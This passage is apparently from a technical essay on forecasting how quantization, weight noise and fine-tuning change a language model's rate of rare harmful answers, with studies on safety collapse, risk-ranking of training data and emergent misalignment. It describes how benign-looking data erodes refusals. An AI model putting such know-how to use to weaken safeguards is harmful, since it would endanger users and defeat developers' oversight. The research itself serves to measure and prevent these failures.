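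The two models may also fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives dangerous instructions as a plain list once in a million answers and hides them in a story once in 100,000. If the less safe model almost always writes a list, the measured rates will follow the trend for lists, and extending the line to the original model will give a rate near one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. The real curve would flatten close to the original model, where harmful answers are too rare for the method to sample.

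### Rounding errors in real models

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits is the most common weight perturbation whose direction is known exactly. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures how often rounding and other alterations change a model's top token, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations include rounding weights, deleting weights or layers, and adding Gaussian noise. Each copy received the same text as its original, so one changed token couldn't affect the next.

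For small changes, the share of top tokens that flip is approximately

½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the margin shift)

A margin is the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two tokens. The formula for token flips resembles the earlier thin-slice formula for greedy decoding, except that it counts flips in both directions. It includes a factor of one half because shifts narrowed the margin about as often as they widened it. A harm rate depends on the number of flips toward harm minus the number away from it, so it can stay the same even when many tokens flip.

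Margins move in proportion to the size of the perturbation, while KL divergence grows with its square. Flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and Felicio found that this held up to about 0.25 nats per token (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Most 4-bit models were within this range, with a median of 0.108. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit shifts, so 0.108 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.46. If the gap between a refusal and a harmful token moves by that much, the probability of a rare harmful token rises or falls by a factor of 1.6. The greedy answer almost never changes, because the refusal usually leads by far more than 0.46. The actual shift in the gap could be larger, since KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens.

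Felicio also found that most compression methods disturb margins about as much as random noise with the same Fisher information. But the study used ordinary text, and refusals may be more sensitive to rounding. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit rounding with three levels of random weight noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of HarmBench prompts that drew a harmful answer according to three judges, and the perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

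| Change | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Low noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Medium noise | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| High noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding did less damage to ordinary text than even the lowest level of noise, but it increased harmful answers more, according to all three judges. Developers can't infer a change in the harm rate from general damage alone. The harm rises gradually with the noise, without an obvious flat basin. One possible reason is that this model already answered about a tenth of the prompts harmfully, so it may have been close to the threshold on many others. The judges disagree most at high noise, perhaps because a search for refusal phrases counts garbled text as compliance.

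Rounding can also leave compliance with harmful requests unchanged or appear to reduce it. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from SORRY-Bench, another set of requests that a model should refuse. The model complied with 14.7% of them at the original 16 bits and 13.3% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the rate fell to 11.0% with AWQ, which uses sample data to protect the most important weights, and rose to 19.0% with a simpler method. The standard error of the differences from the 16-bit rate is about three percentage points if the samples are independent, so none of them is clearly more than chance. On a separate test of willingness to deceive, the simpler method raised compliance from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

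In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the simpler 4-bit method raised SORRY-Bench compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also broke much of the model's output, and the share of highly repetitive answers rose from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the model repeated variations of a sentence about "insinuating". If the judge counts such answers as compliance, the measured harm rate rises even though the model has become less capable of causing harm. A forecast based on the original model's harmful answers would not predict this rise, because few of those answers resemble the repetitive ones.

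Edits change far fewer weights than rounding does, but they can still be unsafe. In Qi, Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to the top-ranked 0.1% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights raised the share of harmful answers from 15.3% to 42.4%. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) derives a limit on how much an edit can change one layer's output, given the size of the edited weights and of the inputs they multiply. The limit assumes that the layer's inputs stay fixed, and the paper notes that it guarantees nothing about the edited model's behavior. An edit changes the inputs to later layers, and once the model generates a different token, the inputs to every layer change.

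## Can the effect of fine-tuning be forecast before training?

Before fine-tuning, the developer has to predict the direction v from the training examples, the learning rate and the number of steps, because they can't yet subtract the old weights from the new ones.

The first training step is easy to predict, because it follows a gradient the developer can compute on the original model. But that step changes the weights, so the second step follows a slightly different gradient, and a typical run takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

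### One training step

Standard fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each example answer z. With a learning rate η, one step of plain gradient descent moves the weights from θ to

θ + η∇log p(z)

The log-probability of any other answer y changes by its own gradient times this movement, plus an error proportional to η²:

change in log p(y) ≈ η ∇log p(y) · ∇log p(z)

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) use this kind of formula to study how learning one answer affects the probability of others, including answers to different prompts. For example, learning to answer a cooking question makes hacking instructions more likely if the gradients for the two answers point in similar directions.

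To forecast harm, average both sides over the model's harmful answers. The average of ∇log p(y) is G, the gradient of log P, so

change in log P ≈ η G · ∇log p(z)

A developer who has estimated G from tail samples for known weight changes can therefore reuse it to score training examples. Each example needs one gradient, so scoring a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training on it once. But a random sample is enough to estimate the average effect.

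Most fine-tunes use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Its first step is close to the learning rate η times the sign of each gradient component, so the forecast should use that direction instead of the raw gradient.

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) splits the one-step formula into a gap, a similarity and a normalization. The gap between the model's current prediction and the training answer drives the update. The similarity between the training prompt and another prompt, measured by the model's gradients, determines how much the update affects the prediction for the other prompt. In one test on handwritten digits, training on a 4 made a classifier more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its prediction for a 0.

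Because the probabilities must sum to one, a token's log-probability changes by the shift in its own logit minus the average logit shift across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a million can therefore gain as much log-probability as a common one.

### Why the first step is a poor guide to the sixtieth

Suppose a model's answer to a certain harmful prompt is harmful exactly when it opens with "Sure", which happens once in a million samples. A developer fine-tunes the model on harmless questions whose answers all open with "Sure". Before fine-tuning, the model opens its answers to those questions with "Sure" 20% of the time and with "The" otherwise. For simplicity, suppose also that training changes only the output layer, and that the harmful prompt is half as similar to a harmless one as two harmless ones are to each other.

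If the first step raises the logit of "Sure" by 0.08 on the harmless questions, the logit rises by 0.04 on the harmful prompt, and the harm rate goes up by 4%. Later steps raise the logit by less. After about 60 steps, the model opens its harmless answers with "Sure" 90% of the time, and each step raises the logit by an eighth as much as the first did. By then the harm rate has risen by a factor of 2.4, while a forecast that repeats the first step 60 times predicts a factor of 11.

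The error here comes from assuming that training will continue at its initial speed, not from the curvature of log P, which log-linear extrapolation also ignores.

Fine-tuning can also make a response more likely at first and then less likely. Ren fine-tuned several models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples of preferred answers, and tracked 14 kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The log-probability of the training answers rose throughout, but rephrased versions of those answers became more likely and then less likely. Ungrammatical text became less likely from the start. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even though they didn't fit the prompt.

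Ren's explanation is that training raises the probability of a rephrased answer because it resembles the training answer, but also lowers it as that exact answer gains probability. The first effect weakens as the model's predictions approach the training answer, and the second becomes larger than the first. A forecast from the first step would therefore get the sign of the later change wrong. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so these results concern unlikely outputs, but a harm rate sums the probabilities of many such answers, and that sum could change differently from the probability of any one answer.

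Some training methods also make certain answers less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and training lowers the probability of a token that was already rare. In the output-layer model, every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so the top token's logit rises most. Each of the other rare tokens loses about nine times as much log-probability as the top token gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why too much DPO can make even the preferred answers less likely. A safety fine-tune of this kind could lower the probability of rare harmful answers that are not in its training data, but only if the model's top choice in that context is safe.

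### When does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

In a fully linear model, each output equals its original value plus a fixed gradient times the change in the weights. Similarities between examples then never change, so a forecaster can work out the whole training run in advance. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues examined whether real language models behave this way. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malladi and colleagues found that they can under certain conditions, including a meaningful prompt that introduces the task, but don't always.

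Rahimi Afzal and colleagues encourage linear behavior by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ/2 times the squared distance from the original weights. For models trained on squared error, they prove that after a training time t the weights have moved by at most

C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where C depends on the initial error and on how steeply the outputs change with the weights. Without the penalty, this limit is Ct and grows for as long as training continues. With it, the limit levels off at C/λ. They also bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear version. A stronger penalty tightens that bound, but it can also stop the model from learning the task.

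This bound is little help in predicting rare harmful outputs. It covers outputs on the training examples, not on harmful prompts, and it grows with training time. Language models also usually train on log-probabilities rather than squared error. Even if a similar bound held for logits, an error of 1 in the logit of a rare token would change its probability by a factor of 2.7.

Ren relies on the weaker assumption that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable even when their sizes change. In the digit classifier, the sizes changed a lot during training, but the ranking was roughly stable after about 30 passes through the data. If language models behave the same way, the one-step formula should be better at ranking training examples by risk than at predicting the harm rate they will produce.

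### Ranking training examples by risk

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tests such a ranking using two reference directions in weight space. The researchers fine-tune a model on 3,000 harmful examples to get a danger direction, and use DPO on safety data to get a safety direction. They then compute the weight update that each candidate training example would cause. The example's risk score is the cosine between that update and the danger direction minus its cosine with the safety direction, summed over the model's weight matrices.

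To test the scores, they ranked examples from Dolly and Alpaca, two sets of ordinary instructions. They then took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-risk ranks to the lowest, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group, and counted harmful answers to a standard set of harmful questions. The table gives the percentages of harmful answers for a danger direction based on the BeaverTails dataset.

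| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

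With a second danger direction included, harm fell steadily from the highest-risk group to the lowest in 10 of 12 settings. Each of five competing methods produced this pattern in at most one of six settings. The average gap in harm between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 50 percentage points, against 44 for a simpler method that uses a reward model to score each example's safety. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ordered the groups correctly, apart from one tie, when the researchers trained versions with 14 and 32 billion weights.

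These results are striking because the data contain almost nothing a content filter would flag. But the researchers computed the danger part of each score at a checkpoint from a pilot fine-tune where safety was changing quickly, so the scores aren't a pure forecast from the original model. When scores from the most sensitive checkpoint didn't predict harm consistently, they sometimes chose another, so the test results influenced the method. With a less sensitive starting point on Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the highest-risk group's harm rate dropped from 71% to 38%, and the ranking of the groups was no longer perfect.

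The risk score also differs from the one-step formula in ignoring gradient length. The formula uses the full inner product, so an example with a longer gradient has a larger effect. Including length in the score made the ranking much worse, with the third group producing the most harm, because short answers have long gradients and got high scores whether or not they were dangerous. Adam may partly explain why ignoring length works better. Doubling the length of every gradient in a group leaves the training steps about the same size, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

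These results concern only common behavior. The researchers used greedy decoding, and the smallest nonzero figure, 0.18%, corresponds to one harmful answer out of about 550. The 0.0% for Llama-2 is consistent with a tail probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. It is unknown whether the same scores would rank datasets by their effect on such a tail, although a developer could test this by replacing the danger direction with G.

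### How a safe first step can lead to an unsafe path

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that first-order forecasts miss the main way in which harmless fine-tuning damages safety. A model with two weights is enough to see the idea. Let x be a weight that the new task needs to increase, and y a weight on which safety depends. Both start at zero, and the training loss is

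−x − cxy

At the start, changing y has no effect on the loss, so the first step increases x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training starts to increase y too. After training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is λy²/2, it is about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by about 16, even though the first step causes none.

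Springer and colleagues generalize this to models with any number of weights. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. They assume three things:

- Safety depends strongly on a small set of directions, the sensitive subspace, which they identify from the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher information.
- The initial gradient g is nearly at right angles to that subspace.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward it, which they call curvature coupling.

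Expanding the path of gradient descent in small steps gives

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The first term barely touches the sensitive subspace, so the second one dominates there, and the weights drift into it in proportion to t². Near an optimum, damage grows with the square of the drift, so Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least as fast as t⁴. A defense that removes the sensitive part of the gradient once, at the start, would therefore not be enough.

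The drift is a sound objection to forecasting v from the first gradient, but the fourth-power law derived from it is less secure. The proof leaves an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training, so it doesn't guarantee any damage. A more careful expansion recovers the fourth power if the initial gradient has exactly no first-order effect on the model's answers. It also adds a term of the same size from the curvature of the model's log-probabilities, which can add to the drift or cancel it.

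### Does the quartic law apply to rare harm?

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-likelihood of ideal answers, and assume that the original model already matches the ideal distribution. If that distribution contains no harmful answers, the original harm rate is zero, so log P is undefined. If it contains a few, the model's rare harmful answers count as ideal. They show that a weaker assumption is enough, but that assumption still requires that no small weight change would improve safety to first order.

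More importantly, rare answers barely affect average log-likelihood, just as they barely affect KL divergence. In the two-weight model, the harm rate could be one in a million, and harmful answers could have a weight score of 1 along x, the supposedly safe direction. The Fisher information along x can then be as low as 10⁻⁶, so x would not appear among the sensitive directions. Yet the harm rate would start to rise with the first training step and double by the time x reached 0.69, while the average log-likelihood of the original model's answers would fall by only 3 × 10⁻⁷.

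So the three conditions can all hold while the log response is well above zero. They imply that fine-tuning initially has little effect on typical answers, but it can still have a large first-order effect on rare ones. Even if the log response is zero, log P would usually change in proportion to t², not t⁴, because it depends on the drift itself rather than on its square.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets and had a judge score its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives average scores after training all the weights.

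| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 grade-school math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions chosen to be risky | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

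The same math problems severely damaged one model and did little damage to the other, so a forecast based only on the data's content would fail. Fine-tuning also doesn't always cause damage. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 after both the math problems and the dialogue summaries, slightly below its original score.

Springer and colleagues then calculated how far each fine-tune had moved the weights within the sensitive subspace. After full fine-tuning, this overlap score generally separated the harmless datasets from the dangerous ones, except for the risky Alpaca instructions. After LoRA fine-tuning, the separation wasn't clear. The score can't be calculated before training because its formula uses the finished weight change, although they present it as a way to assess risk in advance.

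The Fisher information had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, as the theory requires. This is weak evidence, because the estimate came from only 100 safe answers. If each answer supplies one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero for any model. None of the experiments tracked damage over training time to see whether it grew as t⁴. The experiments also measured common behavior, and sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which removes much of the tail.

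### Side effects that need no curvature

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about where side effects come from. They prove that even when few-example fine-tuning stays close to linear, it can be impossible to confine a change to its target.

The simplest case is a model whose output is the dot product of its weights with an input. To raise the output on one input a by an amount r, gradient descent adds ra/‖a‖² to the weights. The output on any other input b then changes by r(a·b)/‖a‖². If a·b is 30% of ‖a‖², the output on b changes by 30% as much as the output on a. A penalty on weight movement shrinks both changes in the same proportion, so it doesn't reduce the unintended change relative to the intended one.

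For more complicated models trained on squared error, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average squared spillover. The bound weakens as the number of training examples grows, and it depends on how strongly the directions that fine-tuning uses also affect outputs on other inputs. In experiments on linear and small nonlinear models, this overlap predicted spillover, but the distance between inputs did not.

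This is encouraging for forecasting because the one-step formula can measure first-order spillover. But the theorem doesn't determine the sign of the change, and because it averages over all inputs, it doesn't establish what happens on a few rare ones. In a real fine-tune, first-order spillover and curvature may both contribute to the change. A developer could separate them by comparing the forecast from the original gradients with the measured change in log P.

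### Emergent misalignment

Spillover can be broad. Awasthi and colleagues cite work in which training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to adopt a nineteenth-century persona, even when the questions had nothing to do with birds. Emergent misalignment is the harmful version, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in general. Training on code with deliberate security flaws can cause it, and so can training on bad medical advice. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, bad medical advice raised compliance with harmful requests almost as much as openly harmful examples did.

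The one-step formula doesn't depend on subject matter, so it could in principle predict effects outside medicine that someone reading such a dataset might not expect. If the gradients of bad medical advice line up with G for unrelated harmful prompts, the forecast will rise for those prompts too. The forecaster still has to choose which prompts to check, and the bird names show that the affected prompts may be ones nobody thought of.

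### What if the change is abrupt?

Safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. Springer and colleagues cite studies in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. While the weights moved 6 units along the danger direction, the average safety score of the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B's score also fell in two phases. Llama-3.1-8B's score did so on Dolly but fell more evenly on Alpaca.

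Such a score can collapse suddenly even when the tail changes gradually. Suppose a harm rate starts at one in a million, and each training step adds 0.1 to its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The rate is about 1% after 92 steps, 50% after 138 and 99% after 184. A chart of the harm rate looks flat for half the run and then rises steeply, even though every step adds the same amount to the log-odds. Greedy decoding makes the jump on each prompt even sharper. A log-linear forecast made at step 0 would predict the rise accurately until the harm rate became large.

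A real change in the slope is much more serious. Suppose the harm rate P starts at one in a million, and each of the first 100 training steps raises log P by 0.01. The model then starts to learn a new way of producing harmful outputs, and the slope rises to 0.2. By step 150, the harm rate is about 6%. Log-linear extrapolation from the start predicts an increase by a factor of 4.5, and the linear formula predicts 2.5. More tail samples from the original model would make these predictions more precise but no more accurate, because the later slope does not depend only on the original weights.

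Test scores can't distinguish the two cases, but estimates of log P at a series of checkpoints could. A straight line through them would suggest that the collapse was a threshold effect, and a bend would show that the slope had changed.

A developer can also use checkpoints to forecast a run in short stretches instead of all at once. The total change in log P is the sum of the one-step changes, so the developer can train for one stretch, recompute G and the training gradient, and forecast the next. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the sum of these forecasts approaches the true change as the stretches get shorter. The developer also has to refresh the stored harmful answers as the model changes, or the samples will miss any new kinds of harmful answers.

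## Can random variation in the weights predict the effect of new training data?

Another use of response theory treats a trained model's weights as the fluctuating system and the training data as the force acting on them. A researcher adds random variation to the weights, observes which changes in behavior accompany a lower loss on some new data, and infers what training on that data would do. Unlike forecasting a fine-tune in short stretches, this method does not require following the weights along the path that training takes.

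### A distribution over weights

Let L(θ) be the average loss on the training data of a model with weights θ. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow a distribution from statistical physics and put the loss in the place of energy:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

Here θ* is the trained model's weights, n is the number of training examples, and β is an inverse temperature. A larger nβ concentrates the distribution on weights with low loss. The last term keeps the samples close to the trained model, and γ sets how close.

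To sample from this distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

θ ← θ − (η/2)[nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η z

where η is the step size, z is fresh Gaussian noise for every weight, and a small batch of data supplies an estimate of ∇L. The gradient pulls the weights toward a low loss, the γ term pulls them back toward θ*, and the noise keeps them moving.

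The expression in square brackets is minus the state score of p(θ). Backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients) already computes this expression, apart from batch noise, so learning the score separately would add nothing.

### The susceptibility

Suppose someone replaces a small share κ of the training data with data from a new source, such as legal text. If the loss on the new data is L′, the total loss becomes L + κΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The derivative of log p(θ) with respect to κ, at κ = 0, is

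−nβ(ΔL(θ) − ⟨ΔL⟩)

where the average ⟨ΔL⟩ comes from keeping the total probability at one. For any observable A(θ), the argument that gave the slope of the harm rate now gives

d⟨A⟩/dκ = −nβ Cov(A, ΔL)

The covariance is over weights sampled using the original training data. Baker and colleagues divide this slope by nβ and call the result the susceptibility. If the sampled models that do better on legal text tend to have a higher A, adding legal text to the training data should raise A. The same sampled weights can be used for every new dataset and every observable.

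Baker and colleagues applied the formula to a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Each observable was the model's loss when only one head's weights varied. They perturbed the data by adding more text from a source such as GitHub, or by counting a single token in its context more heavily. They put the single-token responses in a matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head, and looked for its main patterns one layer at a time.

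The largest pattern explained 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. It was nearly the same for all heads and mostly distinguished tokens that end words from tokens that start them. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. This circuit continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text, and earlier experiments had identified its heads. The same separation appeared in all four training runs examined.

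So the responses contain information about the network's structure. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in the responses of a model with 14 million weights, and half of the clusters matched features from a different interpretability method. But both studies used the responses to interpret existing models, not to predict the effect of retraining on changed data.

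### Checking the response by retraining

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the formula in reverse. They choose a change in the observables and solve for the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce it. In the 3-million-weight transformer, they used the second pattern to pick out tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They then multiplied the loss on the strongest of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting.

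With a multiplier of 0, the induction circuit barely formed. With 2 or 4 it formed sooner, and the models trained with 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The theory predicted the direction of the effect correctly every time, although one might have guessed without it that a model learns less about repetition when repeated sequences don't count toward training.

In their other, harder experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, using data in which counting the opening and closing parentheses also gave perfect accuracy. Which rule a model has learned can be determined by testing it on strings omitted from the training data. They used susceptibilities to find training examples that should favor one rule over the other, then trained 100 models on each version of the data. Mean accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%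 with the original data, 0.4% with data meant to favor counting, and 50% with data meant to favor nesting.

Both results went in the intended direction, but one of the predictions behind them was wrong, which the final accuracy alone would not have shown. The examples meant to favor nesting were predicted to raise a measure of the counting solution's complexity, but they lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear formula.

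Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, scaled the method up to a reward model with 9 billion weights, based on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong. The observables were the losses on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the Easy part the better answer has the fancier style, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the worse answer has the fancier style. The researchers reweighted 74,508 training pairs to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, then retrained the model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, and includes a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

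| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the model relied less on style but was no more accurate overall. The same data weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

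As a side effect, Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on safety-related requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs low weights, and resetting the weights to 1 reversed about two-thirds of the drop. When the team used 15 observables, with separate losses for each subject area, the drop was only 1.7 points, but the gain on Hard was also smaller, at 10.2 points. A forecast of harm would likewise miss changes in any behavior that no one had chosen as an observable.

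This experiment is a limited test of linear response because the change was so large. The formula predicted shifts about as big as the losses themselves, and it gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They also chose the target and the strength by trying several and retraining. They conclude that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

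In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also checked whether susceptibilities predicted the direction of an effect. They trained a 15-million-weight transformer on random grids in which occupied squares always connect the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn, and models retrained on more of these grids did learn it faster.

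### Influence functions and flat directions

Statisticians have an older formula for the effect of a change in the data, called the influence function. It assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss and works out how far the minimum moves:

dA/dκ = −∇A · H⁻¹∇ΔL

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The one-step formula for fine-tuning has no H⁻¹ because it describes the start of training, whereas the influence function describes the end, after the weights have settled.

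The covariance formula gives the same answer as the influence function if A and ΔL are nearly linear in the weights and p(θ) is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ). The influence function therefore relies on a Gaussian approximation of the weight distribution, much as the quasi-Gaussian formula relies on a Gaussian score.

The approximation is poor for neural networks because many changes to their weights barely affect the loss. The second derivative is zero along these flat directions, so H has no inverse. A common fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of H, but this doesn't recover the true shape of the distribution.

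For example, take a model with one weight and the loss L = θ⁴, and suppose the new data give ΔL = −θ. The second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the influence function is undefined. The covariance formula still works, and with nβ = 300 and no γ term it gives a slope of 5.9 for the average weight. If 1% of the data changes, the formula predicts that the average will move by 0.059, and the true shift is 0.057.

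The covariance formula accurately predicts how far the weight's average over the distribution moves. However, the minimum moves by 0.136, so a training run that reached it would move the weight more than twice as far.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes the difference in shape by how much of weight space has a loss close to the minimum. If the permitted excess loss shrinks by a factor of 16, the range of weights within that limit shrinks by a factor of 4 for a quadratic loss but only 2 for θ⁴. The exponent in this relation is the local learning coefficient, which is also the measure of complexity in the parentheses experiment. It is half the number of weights at an ordinary quadratic minimum and smaller at a degenerate one, where some directions are flatter than quadratic. The covariance method doesn't need a quadratic minimum. *Thermodynamic Response Functions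 in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) derives similar identities for changes in β and shows that they also hold for degenerate models.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, compared the covariance method with EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. They retrained models on many random subsets of the data and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the resulting losses. The two methods did about equally well on small image classifiers. The covariance method did worse on a fine-tuned 14-million-weight language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. Avoiding the Gaussian approximation has therefore not yet produced better forecasts for language models. The correlations also don't measure whether the predicted changes are the right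 size.

### Does training sample this distribution?

SGLD may not sample p(θ) correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual proofs of its accuracy assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that degenerate models can break this limit. They tested several samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks only multiply matrices together, and their local learning coefficients can be calculated exactly. Plain SGLD gave accurate average estimates only at step sizes where many runs diverged. A version that adapts the step size for each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, they found that plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning.

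Even a perfect sampler would not show that ordinary training produces weights from this distribution. Wang and Murfet call that a hypothesis, with some evidence in its favor. Li and Goldenfeld (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, which analyzes linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, with random inputs and no penalty on large weights.

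When the model has fewer weights than training examples, the effect of a brief push to the weights fades, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds. When it has more weights (d) than examples (N), the examples leave some directions unconstrained, and no gradient pulls the weights back along them. A share 1 − N/d of the push then remains forever, which is half of it if there are twice as many weights as examples. The total response is therefore infinite, and the theorem fails. A penalty on large weights makes the total response finite again.

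The covariance formula holds in both cases because it is an identity about p(θ). The result instead casts doubt on the idea that the trained weights don't depend on the starting weights. Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, but fine-tuning typically uses far fewer examples than the model has weights, so the starting weights probably matter there too.

The γ term keeps the sampled weights near the starting point, but the researcher chooses its strength. Suppose the original loss is flat along one weight, θ, and the new data change the loss by ΔL = −cθ. The sampled weight has variance 1/γ, so the formula predicts a shift of κnβc/γ. Plain gradient descent moves the weight by κct, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Doubling γ halves the predicted shift without changing the model, the data or the training recipe.

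The two shifts agree if γ = nβ/t. With this choice, the formula also works fairly well in directions where the loss is quadratic. For a small change in the data, its prediction is between 77% and 100% of the shift that gradient descent produces in each direction. This suggests a developer could match γ to a planned fine-tune, at least for plain gradient descent. Adam would need a different adjustment for each weight.

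### Using the harm rate as the observable

The observables in these experiments are nearly all losses or quantities built from them. But a model's harm rate P(θ) is also a function of its weights, so the covariance formula applies to it:

d log⟨P⟩/dκ = −nβ Cov(P, ΔL)/⟨P⟩

If the sampled copies of the model that have high harm rates also tend to do well on the new data, training on that data should raise the average harm rate.

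The developer needs an estimate of P for every copy. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 draws of the weights in one of their experiments. At P = 10⁻⁶, estimating each copy's harm rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take 100 million answers, or 200 billion for 2,000 draws. Reweighting a stored set of 1,000 harmful answers from the original model would take only two million evaluations, but it could miss new kinds of harm that appear only in some copies.

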